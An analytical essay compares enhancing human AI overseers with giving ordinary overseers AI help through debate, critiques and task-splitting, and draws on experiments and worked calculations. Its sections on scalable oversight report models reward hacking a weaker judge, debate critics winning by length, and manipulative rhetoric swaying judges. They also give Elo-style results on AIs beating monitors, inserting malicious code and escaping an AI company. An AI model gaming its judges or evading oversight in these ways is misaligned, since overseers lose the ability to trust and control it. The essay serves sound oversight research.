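People already give power to those who know more than they do. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique but can find out how many of the surgeon's patients died. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) describe government similarly, as a principal–agent problem. Officials (the agents) decide on behalf of citizens (the principals), who have no guarantee that the officials are wiser than they are or will serve them.

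A weaker party can also have abler ones check each other. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the analogy of an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. The adult stands for an AI system, but could equally stand for an enhanced person. The child could limit what the adult may do or know, and could also have the candidates criticise one another and then check only simple facts. If one candidate says that another has hidden a debt, for example, the child can telephone the bank. The method fails if the candidates collude, or if they disagree about something the child can't check, such as whether a new product will sell in ten years.

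The psychologist Philip Tetlock described a weakness of such arrangements in an interview with Beck (2017). In a democracy, unlike in most organisations, the people at the top ultimately answer to those at the bottom, but the people at the top have more money and more mental resources for manipulating those below them. Enhancement would increase their mental advantage.

### Human brains, modest gains and slow steps

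In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI differs from people in its motives as well as its ability. Enhanced people would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so others could still understand them. They would need only enough ability to work out how to build a truly aligned superintelligence, and would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

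Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any group has problems with incentives and with members who pursue their own ends, and that these problems matter far more when the group is creating superintelligence. They expect the problems to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement is slow and the institution is well designed. They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

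Having a human brain does not guarantee good conduct, as dictators have shown, but people know what human ambition and greed look like and have spent centuries designing audits and constitutions to contain them. Someone who fears superhuman machines might still fear a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status. The best answer is that a kind person usually behaves well because they care about others, whereas an AI trained to give kind answers may give them for reasons unrelated to caring. Raising the person's cognitive ability should then leave the caring in place, as long as the treatment affects nothing else.

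But shared motives protect only against dishonesty. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose handing alignment to AI partly because nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. An AI's proposal might be a trick or an honest mistake. An enhanced researcher could also make an honest mistake and sincerely believe in a faulty scheme. Ordinary people could not check the scheme, so they would have to rely on the researcher's record or on other enhanced researchers' opinions of it.

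How much kinship reassures people also depends on the size of the gain. An IQ of 175 to 190, a rough reading of "one or two steps" beyond Einstein, is five to six standard deviations above average. If the bell curve holds that far, about 2,300 living people have an IQ of at least 175 and about eight have one of at least 190, so there is a little experience of such people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another advocate of enhancement, proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, written as tsvibt. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. He would stop there because altering the process that creates humans has many risks, and going further would add to them unnecessarily.

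Slow enhancement could replace one wide gap in ability with several narrow ones. Ordinary people would judge a slightly enhanced group, which would judge a slightly abler group, and so on. But mistakes accumulate along the chain. If each of five judgements has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten steps of half the size, each with a 2.5% chance of error, it is about 78%. Smaller steps help much only if halving the gap more than halves the risk of error. If the risk fell to 1.25% per step, all ten judgements would be right 88% of the time. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls as the gap narrows.

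These conditions also favor enhancing adults over embryos. An institute could choose a 40-year-old with a long record of kindness, raise her ability a little and see how she behaved. Embryos have no record, and each step would take 20 to 25 years. The institute could choose among the enhanced children once they had grown up, but those it rejected would keep their abilities and might find other employers. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid this difficulty if it worked, though tsvibt's optimistic limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations.

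### Choosing altruists who know what selectors want

Selectors who look for visible altruism will see as much of it as candidates choose to show. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) measured how readily people adjust their opinions to an audience. They asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

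People who answered anonymously averaged 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores were more liberal. Those expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.5, and those expecting a conservative one averaged 4.4. The shift appeared only among people who had first spent several minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue. This suggests they adjusted by working out how the listener would think, rather than by reflex. More capable candidates would probably be better at working that out, and an enhancement programme would have told them what it was looking for.

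Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 50 of them want power for themselves. An interview passes 80% of the sincere applicants. The result then depends on how well the power-seekers prepare:

| Power-seekers who pass the interview | Their share of those who pass |
|---|---|
| 20%, because they don't disguise themselves | 1.3% |
| 80%, because they rehearse until they seem sincere | 5.0% |
| 95%, because they rehearse more than sincere people do | 5.9% |

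In the middle case the interview is useless, since 5% of the applicants were power-seekers. In the last case the programme would have done better to choose applicants at random.

Better evidence of altruism comes from times when a candidate had nothing to gain. Selectors could look at what candidates did years before the programme existed, and interview their former subordinates rather than their former employers. They could also approach people who had not applied. Secret generosity is more convincing than public generosity, but harder to find. This evidence would become less reliable with each intake, because ambitious students and their parents would start to build the right sort of record.

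Even a perfect choice would only establish what the candidates were like before they had enhanced abilities and a powerful post.

### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has given a general reason to expect it. Machine-learning systems often work well in situations like those in their training data but fail in unfamiliar ones, or when somebody designs an input to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to assume that human values are more robust.

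Even an AI trying to help could therefore do damage. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. If somebody asked it for moral guidance, it might find a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. People could also use AI to change one another's values on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target accepts the new value. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to teach a machine that difference. Cutting a person off from all outside influence would protect them but also prevent them from learning anything.

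*Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes a blunter version that compares a human to a badly designed AI "full of security holes" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's description of humans as "pre-aligned" holds only for conditions like those people have lived in so far. Most people have had limited power and lived among equals who could object to what they did. An enhanced overseer might have neither protection, and would work all day with systems that can produce persuasive arguments.

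A natural reply is that people slow down when an argument leads somewhere that feels wrong, and that explicit reasoning has served humanity well in places very unlike the ones where it evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both may err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning. Some arguments may also fool careful thinkers. People also disown some of their desires. A gambler who can't leave the machine may wish he had never learned to enjoy it. This is evidence against another reply, that a person's values cannot be mistaken because there is nothing outside them for them to match.

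Greater ability might make reasoning a stronger check, but enhancement would also put the overseer in a less familiar situation. This concern is a reason to keep any overseer in conditions where human judgement has worked before, with time to think, limited powers and colleagues who can say no. It applies to ordinary overseers too, so it doesn't justify preferring them.

The risk of drift also depends on the method. tsvibt considers it much higher for brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software) than for the other methods, which modify a normal human brain. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer are especially important to values, but they are more varied than the outer layer and would take much more work to model accurately. Engineers would fill in missing details by seeing what worked, and they might end up with a copy that solved problems well but cared about different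 things than the original person.

Embryo selection cannot cause value drift in the strict sense, because an embryo has no values to drift from. Parents and governments would have to wait to see what the child grew up to care about. A child who learned that others had created them to supervise AI might reasonably refuse the job.

When an adult's values change, it can be hard to tell drift from learning. Suppose an overseer becomes much less attached to her country after gaining 20 IQ points. She may have lost something, or the change may reflect better understanding. Before treatment, she could write down which causes of change she would accept, such as new facts or long arguments with friends, and which she would not, such as a side effect or a year of isolation. Old colleagues could then help her judge which kind of cause was responsible. This would be easier after a small gain, because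 they could still follow her reasons.

### Blind spots that a whole panel shares

Several overseers can catch one member's mistake if the others don't make the same one. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of the faults in a system, independently of one another, and decide by majority vote. The panel misses a fault when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If three enhanced overseers replaced them, each might miss only 5% of faults. But four of those five percentage points could come from a blind spot all three share, such as a kind of deception that none of them has learned to imagine. The panel would then miss those four faults in every 100 however it voted. Each member would miss only about one of the other 96, and two members would rarely miss the same one, so the panel would miss 4.0% in total. That is more than the ordinary panel misses, even though each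 enhanced overseer misses half as many faults as an ordinary one.

A panel can also use a stricter rule, under which a single objection stops the system's release. The table gives the share of faults missed under both rules, assuming that the ordinary overseers' mistakes are unrelated to the blind spot:

| Panel | Majority vote | One objection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | 2.8% | 0.1% |
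| Three enhanced, with the shared blind spot | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Three enhanced, with independent mistakes | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Two enhanced with the blind spot, one ordinary | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| One enhanced, two ordinary | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Adding one ordinary overseer to two enhanced ones doesn't help under majority voting, because the other two outvote them. If that person can stop the release alone, the panel misses a tenth as many faults, but it also raises more false alarms. If each member independently objects to 5% of sound systems, a panel of three that needs only one objection to stop a release will block about 14% of them.

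Real ordinary overseers also share blind spots, which would change the comparison. If a shared blind spot accounted for four of the ten percentage points in each ordinary overseer's miss rate, their panel of three would miss 5.1% by majority vote, more than the enhanced panel. The calculation therefore counts against enhancement only if enhanced overseers resemble one another more than ordinary ones do.

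Enhanced overseers might easily share the same flaws. Laboratories that used the same polygenic score would favour the same variants in every child, including any with side effects on judgement. If a whole team took modafinil during an emergency, its members could all become overconfident at once. If one institute educated all the enhanced children, it would pass on its mistakes to them, and a programme that recruited only people who shared its founders' view of AI risk would have nobody inclined to question that view. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that in intelligence agencies, reviewers who are too alike in outlook can fail to catch errors in a draft. A programme should therefore recruit people with different enhancements, schooling and outlooks, and have them record their verdicts before they talk to one another.

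Making enhancement widely available would produce even more variety. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), tsvibt argues for wide access on other grounds. If only a few people have a technology that increases their power, people with deviant morals might capture it, or those with access might start to behave badly. If everyone has it, the majority can better restrain them. Wide access is a sensible answer to the fear of a ruling class, and it would also narrow the gap between overseers and the public. But it would take decades, it would give more wrongdoers greater ability, and it is a very different plan from Yudkowsky and Soares's small "crack team".

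Wide access would not remove the danger of deference, either. tsvibt hopes that AI researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings if many obviously smarter people agreed with them. That would be good if the smarter people were right, but if they shared a blind spot, their agreement would silence the critics who might have noticed it.

### When having to justify oneself helps

Employers usually try to control powerful staff by making them justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. This kind of accountability often fails to improve judgement. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher in this field found that most forms of accountability do not help, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted" ones make people more self-critical.

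Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the evidence found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and not reveal its own views. It should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions.

The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues shows why timing matters. Raters scored the complexity of participants' written thoughts from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who weighed several considerations and related them to one another. Among people who wrote before stating an opinion, anonymous participants averaged 1.56 and those who expected to face a listener with unknown views averaged 2.05. Among people who had already stated an opinion, expecting to face that listener lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. They seem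 to have put their effort into defending what they had said. Complex thoughts are not always correct, but people who look only for reasons they were right are unlikely to find a mistake.

An overseer who has publicly called a model safe and then faces a hostile committee is in the same position as the people who had already committed themselves. In another experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Reviewers would do better to tell overseers at the outset that they will have to explain themselves, and to ask for arguments on both sides before asking for a verdict.

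Reviewers also have to decide whether to reward good results or good methods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. Forecasters were randomly assigned to be accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning or both equally. The groups' average forecasts earned Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.28 for accuracy, 0.33 for reasoning and 0.30 for both. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it also received no feedback and the researchers had not matched it to the others, so accountability may explain only part of the difference. Forecasters accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts.

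Rewarding accuracy therefore suits routine checks, where reviewers soon learn who was right. But it can encourage cheating. Tetlock and Mellers recount that managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services. These tactics lost the company money. An overseer could raise an accuracy score by taking on easy cases or relabelling mistakes as near misses, and an enhanced overseer would probably be better at both.

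In the most important decisions, reviewers may never learn who was right. If an overseer delays a model and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been harmless or the delay may have prevented a disaster, so reviewers have to judge the overseer's method. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, explain why this may work less well in real organisations than in laboratories. Participants in most experiments don't know what their evaluators consider a good method, so they think carefully. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure even when it is defective and later say they did everything correctly. Patil and colleagues add that people respond badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent, which matters if trust in institutions makes people fairer judges.

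An institute also has to decide how independent its overseers should be. Tetlock and Mellers describe this choice for intelligence analysts. If politicians can punish them for unwelcome reports, analysts may tell politicians what they want to hear. But analysts who answer only to one another may ignore legitimate requests and write only for their peers. Enhanced overseers could drift towards this kind of isolation simply because nobody else could follow their work.

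Overseers who answer to the public could be pushed to approve unsafe models. Suppose an overseer has a sound but highly technical reason to think a popular model is unsafe. If voters can't follow the reason and will remove anyone who withholds the model, approving it is the overseer's safest way to keep the job. A single long term without reappointment would remove that pressure, but Brazilian mayors who could not stand again stole more than those who could. A reasonable compromise is to let an outside body dismiss overseers for lying, hiding evidence or exceeding their powers, but not for reaching an unpopular conclusion. The institute could also promise to compensate anyone who was alone in giving a warning that later proved correct. Tetlock and Mellers see rewards for accuracy as a way to encourage such dissent.

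### Where the regress stops

Ordinary people do not have to match enhanced overseers in ability if they have a simpler way to check the overseers' work. The more of that work they can check, the less they need to know about an overseer's character. For example, someone can plant known bugs in code and count how many a reviewer finds, even if they could not have found the bugs themselves. A computer can verify a formal proof, however clever the person who found it. Routine checks like these require almost no further layers of overseers, even if the gap in ability is large.

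The gap in ability matters more when the work is harder to check. A mathematician can often follow a proof she could never have discovered if its author explains every step. An enhanced researcher could likewise explain an alignment scheme to slightly less able colleagues, who could explain it to others, until ordinary people could see at least which assumptions it depended on. If the explanation broke down along the way, that would be a reason to wait. Larger gaps between the groups would make a breakdown more likely and make honest misunderstanding harder to tell from deceit.

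Where nobody can check an enhanced overseer's work, others have to rely on what they know of the overseer's motives. This favours choosing people who were already adults with long records before they were enhanced, and whose former colleagues still see them often enough to notice a change. Even good evidence about motives leaves a small chance of error, and misjudging one person in a very powerful post could be enough to cause serious harm.

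Giving overseers power that others can withdraw limits the damage from such a mistake, but a formal right to dismiss them is not enough. If only the enhanced overseers understand the AI systems, nobody will dare to dismiss them. Some banks make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, so that a colleague has to do their work and may discover fraud. An AI company could do the same with its overseers, and give other people control of the computers, money and appointments. If the systems could not run safely for two weeks without a particular person, that person would already have too much power.

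None of this protects people once someone has built a superintelligence that they cannot switch off. In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, enhanced researchers would eventually announce that they knew how to build one safely, and ordinary people could not test that claim by letting them try. Ordinary people could withdraw the researchers' power only before construction began, so they would need to keep control of both the decision to build and the chips required.

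## Compare enhancement with giving ordinary overseers better help

Ordinary people who keep control of that decision still have to make it well, and they could try getting better help instead of relying on abler overseers. In amplified oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, human overseers get help from AI so that they can judge work they could not judge alone. An AI company can try this with its existing staff, and several groups tested it on people in 2025 and 2026. Its obvious weakness is that the help comes from the same kind of system the overseer is supposed to be checking.

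### How the help works

Suppose an AI agent has written a 300-page report concluding that a new model is safe to release, and the overseer can't follow all of it.

One approach is for an assistant to break "Is this report sound?" into smaller questions, such as whether the testers used the final version of the model and whether they ran enough tests. The assistant answers the ones it is confident about, passes the rest to the overseer and combines the answers into a verdict. The overseer never has to understand the whole report, but the verdict depends on the assistant choosing the right questions. If it leaves out whether the model knew it was being tested, nobody will look into it.

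With AI critiques, a second AI searches the report for flaws, and the overseer decides whether they are real. Checking a suspected flaw is usually easier than finding it, just as confirming a spelling mistake is easier than spotting it. If a critique is too technical for the overseer to judge, another AI can criticise it.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the argument can narrow from a whole report to a single number that the judge can look up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a yes-or-no problem at all, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits of the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a million bits of input, that is some multiple of 20, and doubling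 the input raises the 20 only to 21. The theorem assumes that the judge reads those bits correctly. Debate also relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which only experiments can establish.

### Splitting and critiques in practice

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting on 191 questions that an AI model was unusually unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on expert-level questions and 10 points on facts that required a web search. It didn't rise at all on spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI split up the subject of a conversation instead of the question of whether one of the speakers was lying. The figures are rough because there were so few questions of each kind, but the task that showed no improvement is the closest to an overseer's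 job.

In the larger test by Shi and colleagues, raters with this kind of help corrected fewer of the AI's errors. On one set of questions, the assistant had already filled in 96% of the parts. Another form of help gave raters three possible answers in random order. On a test of spotting lies, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Yet both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness.

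Shi and colleagues also tried having people and AI work separately, then choosing between their answers. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time, against 65.3% for the AI alone. The rules they tested for choosing, based on each side's confidence, did slightly worse on average than simply using the better of the two.

Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested human raters and an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the AI judged 87.7% correctly. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and gave people the 280 sentences on which it was least sure. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which raised overall accuracy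 to 89.3%. When raters could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its opinion, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Part of that last gain may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. So the benefits of skill and help don't just add together, and an assistant that suits ordinary overseers might do little for enhanced ones, or even hinder them.

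There is less evidence that critiques help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 Chinese graduates hard school-leaving mathematics questions. The graduates got 43.8% right alone, 68.8% after seeing two answers from an AI model and 70.3% after also seeing two AI critiques. The model itself scored 63.3%, so the graduates added something of their own. But nearly all of their improvement came from seeing the answers. The critiques added one correct answer in 64, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered the score to 65.6%.

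### Debates before human judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but later debates did when only the debaters could read the text. Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The judges could question the AIs between rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar technical subjects, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially.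 They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
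| Carro and colleagues, debate with a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point rise in the third row overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate judges happened to start lower than the judges with a single adviser. The debate judges finished 9 points ahead, and with roughly 100 people in each experiment, a difference that size could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' result is firmer. In their experiment, when a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, only 49.3% of judges still gave that answer afterwards.

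Carro and colleagues' other results suggest that a panel can vote without discussing the debate first, since discussion did not improve judges' accuracy and counting their separate votes worked well. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. A company could accept those judgements and send the rest for more work. It could not safely replace the people with cheaper AI judges, because most of the weaker models did not clearly improve with debate and some became less accurate.

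Debate also fails in some settings. When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments in a single round, accuracy did not improve. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved 369 judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

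An AI that trains on debates may discover such tricks itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI deciding whether each solution deserved a reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then held up. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every argument by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words.

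No experiment has compared debate with enhancement. In the quiz by Cefala and colleagues, people scored about one percentage point higher for each extra puzzle they solved on a 12-puzzle IQ test. Debate's 7-point gain in the COVID-19 experiment would then match about seven more puzzles, a large difference in ability, though the tasks are so different that this is only a rough comparison. A panel that is right 65% of the time is still wrong about one question in three, which is too often when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

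### When the AI pulls further ahead

The AIs in these experiments were not far beyond their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and an AI that tries to get something past it, and borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

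The gap is the AI's rating minus the overseer's, each measured at the task in question.

| AI's lead | Overseer wins |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 300 points | 15% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 500 points | 5% |

In an invented case, the AI leads by 400 points and the overseer wins 9% of the time. An enhancement worth 100 points raises that to 15%. If the AI gains 100 points a year, its lead is back to 400 a year later, so the enhancement offsets one year of the AI's gains. If the enhancement took 25 years to arrive, the AI would by then lead by 2,900 points. The enhancement would cut that lead to 2,800 and raise the overseer's chance of winning from about one in 18 million to one in 10 million.

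Help that improves along with AI can slow the growth of the AI's lead. Suppose an assistant adds nothing to the overseer's rating today, but its contribution grows by 50 points a year. After ten years the AI leads by 900 points instead of 1,400, and the overseer is about 18 times as likely to win. The overseer's chance is still only 0.6%, so slowing the growth of the lead is not enough if the lead keeps growing for long. If governments halted AI development, the AI's rating would stop rising and a 100-point enhancement would keep its full value.

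Engels and colleagues measured the results of contests between AI models and calculated the highest success rate that a chain of overseers could reach, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, that rate was 13.5% for finding a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious features in code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape from an AI company. It was 51.7% in debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

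How much greater ability helped depended on the contest. In debates, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges. In the coding contest, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked. If people resemble these models, enhancement would help debate judges most, so a company would have to choose the right oversight procedure before it could benefit from more capable staff.

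The model leaves out a good deal. Every player was an AI, but Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker AIs respond differently to debate. Nobody has placed human IQ on this scale, so the 100 points in the example don't correspond to any known treatment. The researchers told the AIs to deceive, whereas a real system might be honest or might cheat only occasionally. The calculation also assumes that the links in the chain fail independently, although a shared blind spot could make them all fail. Unlike a chess player, an overseer who is losing the argument can refuse permission until someone produces better evidence.

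### Answers that a machine can check

Sometimes the gap in ability hardly matters, because a computer can check the work. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer checks had confirmed it.

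Someone who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 working years to read the proof, and a person with an IQ of 190 would not be much quicker. Instead of reading it, people need to confirm that the statement at the end, which is short, is the one Riemann made, and that the checking software works, which they can test on thousands of other proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares see a difficulty in checking an AI's solution to alignment, which is that nobody has a correct solution to compare it with. Nobody had a correct proof to compare this one with either, but people could still check it.

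Most questions in oversight have no such checker because nobody can state them precisely enough. A programmer can write "this program never opens a network connection" in a formal language and perhaps prove it. But "this model won't deceive the people who use it" has no agreed formal version, because it covers situations no one has listed and people disagree about what counts as deception. Kenton and colleagues list summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples of tasks without an answer key. They chose mathematics for their experiment because they could look up the answers.

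A formal proof can also establish the wrong property. If an engineer defines "safe" as "never leaves this computer", a proof checker will accept a proof that a model is safe even if the model stays on the computer and persuades its operators to do the damage. Turning a vague worry into the right formal statement takes insight and self-criticism, and a more capable human could probably help most with this step.

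### Would enhancement arrive in time?

Embryo methods would take decades to produce working adults, and stimulant drugs, which adults can take now, don't raise general intelligence much. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a halt to AI development a precondition. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause comes first, but argues in *New cause area* that work on enhancement is worthwhile even for people who expect powerful AI soon. He thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any mental work people can) will arrive within 15 years. A pause also needs a way out, and he estimates that having one in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk by about a percentage point.

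A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let *h* be the chance in any year that someone builds an AI that causes a catastrophe, and suppose that the danger ends once enhanced people are at work. Getting them ten years sooner then lowers the total risk by:

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
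| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

Reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by even one percentage point matters a great deal, so Benson-Tilsen's reply is persuasive if the yearly risk is 10%, but hardly persuasive if it is 20%. The calculation also favors enhancement by assuming that enhanced people would succeed in ending the danger. If they had a 30% chance of doing so, every figure in the last column would fall to 30% of its value.

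The table supports Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed order, with a halt before enhancement. A halt that cut the yearly risk from 10% to 2% would make the same ten years of progress on enhancement about eight times as valuable. Someone who expects no halt and rapid AI progress should put nearly all their effort into overseers who are already adults. Most forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, which is some reason to favor this focus on adults.

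### Would abler people make AI safer, or only faster?

Benson-Tilsen also has to show that enhancement, if it did arrive, would lower the risk from AI. Writing as tsvibt, he starts with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom helped devise to expose status quo bias. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. He concludes that raising it would probably help.

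He admits that this is not really a proof, and a critic can disagree with him at the opening question. A less intelligent humanity might take another century to build dangerous AI, or never manage it. On that view, people would be safer if they were less clever, though they would also be worse at curing diseases and much else.

His better argument is that achieving good outcomes takes more ideas than causing bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Building an AI that wreaks havoc likewise takes less understanding than building one that is good for people. The builders of dangerous AI can also learn from repeated failures, while the people trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt and have to work out how beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps destruction.

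Persson and Savulescu also began from the claim that it is easier to harm than to help, and concluded that cognitive enhancement is dangerous. The disagreement is about which abilities people still lack. If people can already cause a disaster, making them more capable adds little to the danger and may help them find the missing remedy. If causing a disaster still requires a few more ideas, enhanced people could come up with those too.

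How soon researchers learn to make AI safe matters as much as whether they can. Suppose that at the present pace they would build a dangerous superintelligence in 15 years and learn how to make one safe in 20. If enhancement doubled the speed of both kinds of work, those times would fall to seven and a half years and ten. The dangerous superintelligence would still come first, and governments would have half as long to react. For safety to come first, enhancement would have to speed up safety research by at least a third more than it sped up work on superintelligence itself. Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas suggests that it might, but AI companies could use high salaries and powerful computers to draw enhanced researchers into building superintelligence instead.

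He accepts that many more smart people would mean more people working on dangerous AI, which would raise the risk. He answers that persuading society to stop rewarding such work is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true over a century, but it doesn't help if the first enhanced graduates take the jobs on offer before anyone has solved that problem.

He also hopes that more capable AI researchers would see the danger in what they were building, since they could work out its consequences more easily. He concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into believing something false, but he expects this to become harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Someone who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though the virus is invisible, and a sufficiently capable researcher might feel the same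 about a dangerous AI. The experiments on motivated reasoning give this only limited support. More capable people made fewer mistakes, but they generally favoured their own side about as much as others did, and an AI researcher would have a salary and reputation to protect.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which covers ways enhancement might do harm, points out that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. The commenter infers that intelligence has little to do with strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. If so, enhancement could produce more hard problems without producing people who deal with them. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because most people of every ability work on something else, and some of the 11 million have considered the danger and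 think it small. A better test would be whether concern about AI rises with ability among people who have studied the arguments.

### The two routes compared

| | Enhancing overseers | Helping ordinary overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for drugs, decades for embryo methods | Weeks or months for a new assistant |
| Size of gain | About 7 IQ points from embryo selection, as a prediction; effect on oversight unmeasured | From a loss to gains of more than 30 points of accuracy, depending on task and design |
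| New dependence on AI | Little | Considerable |
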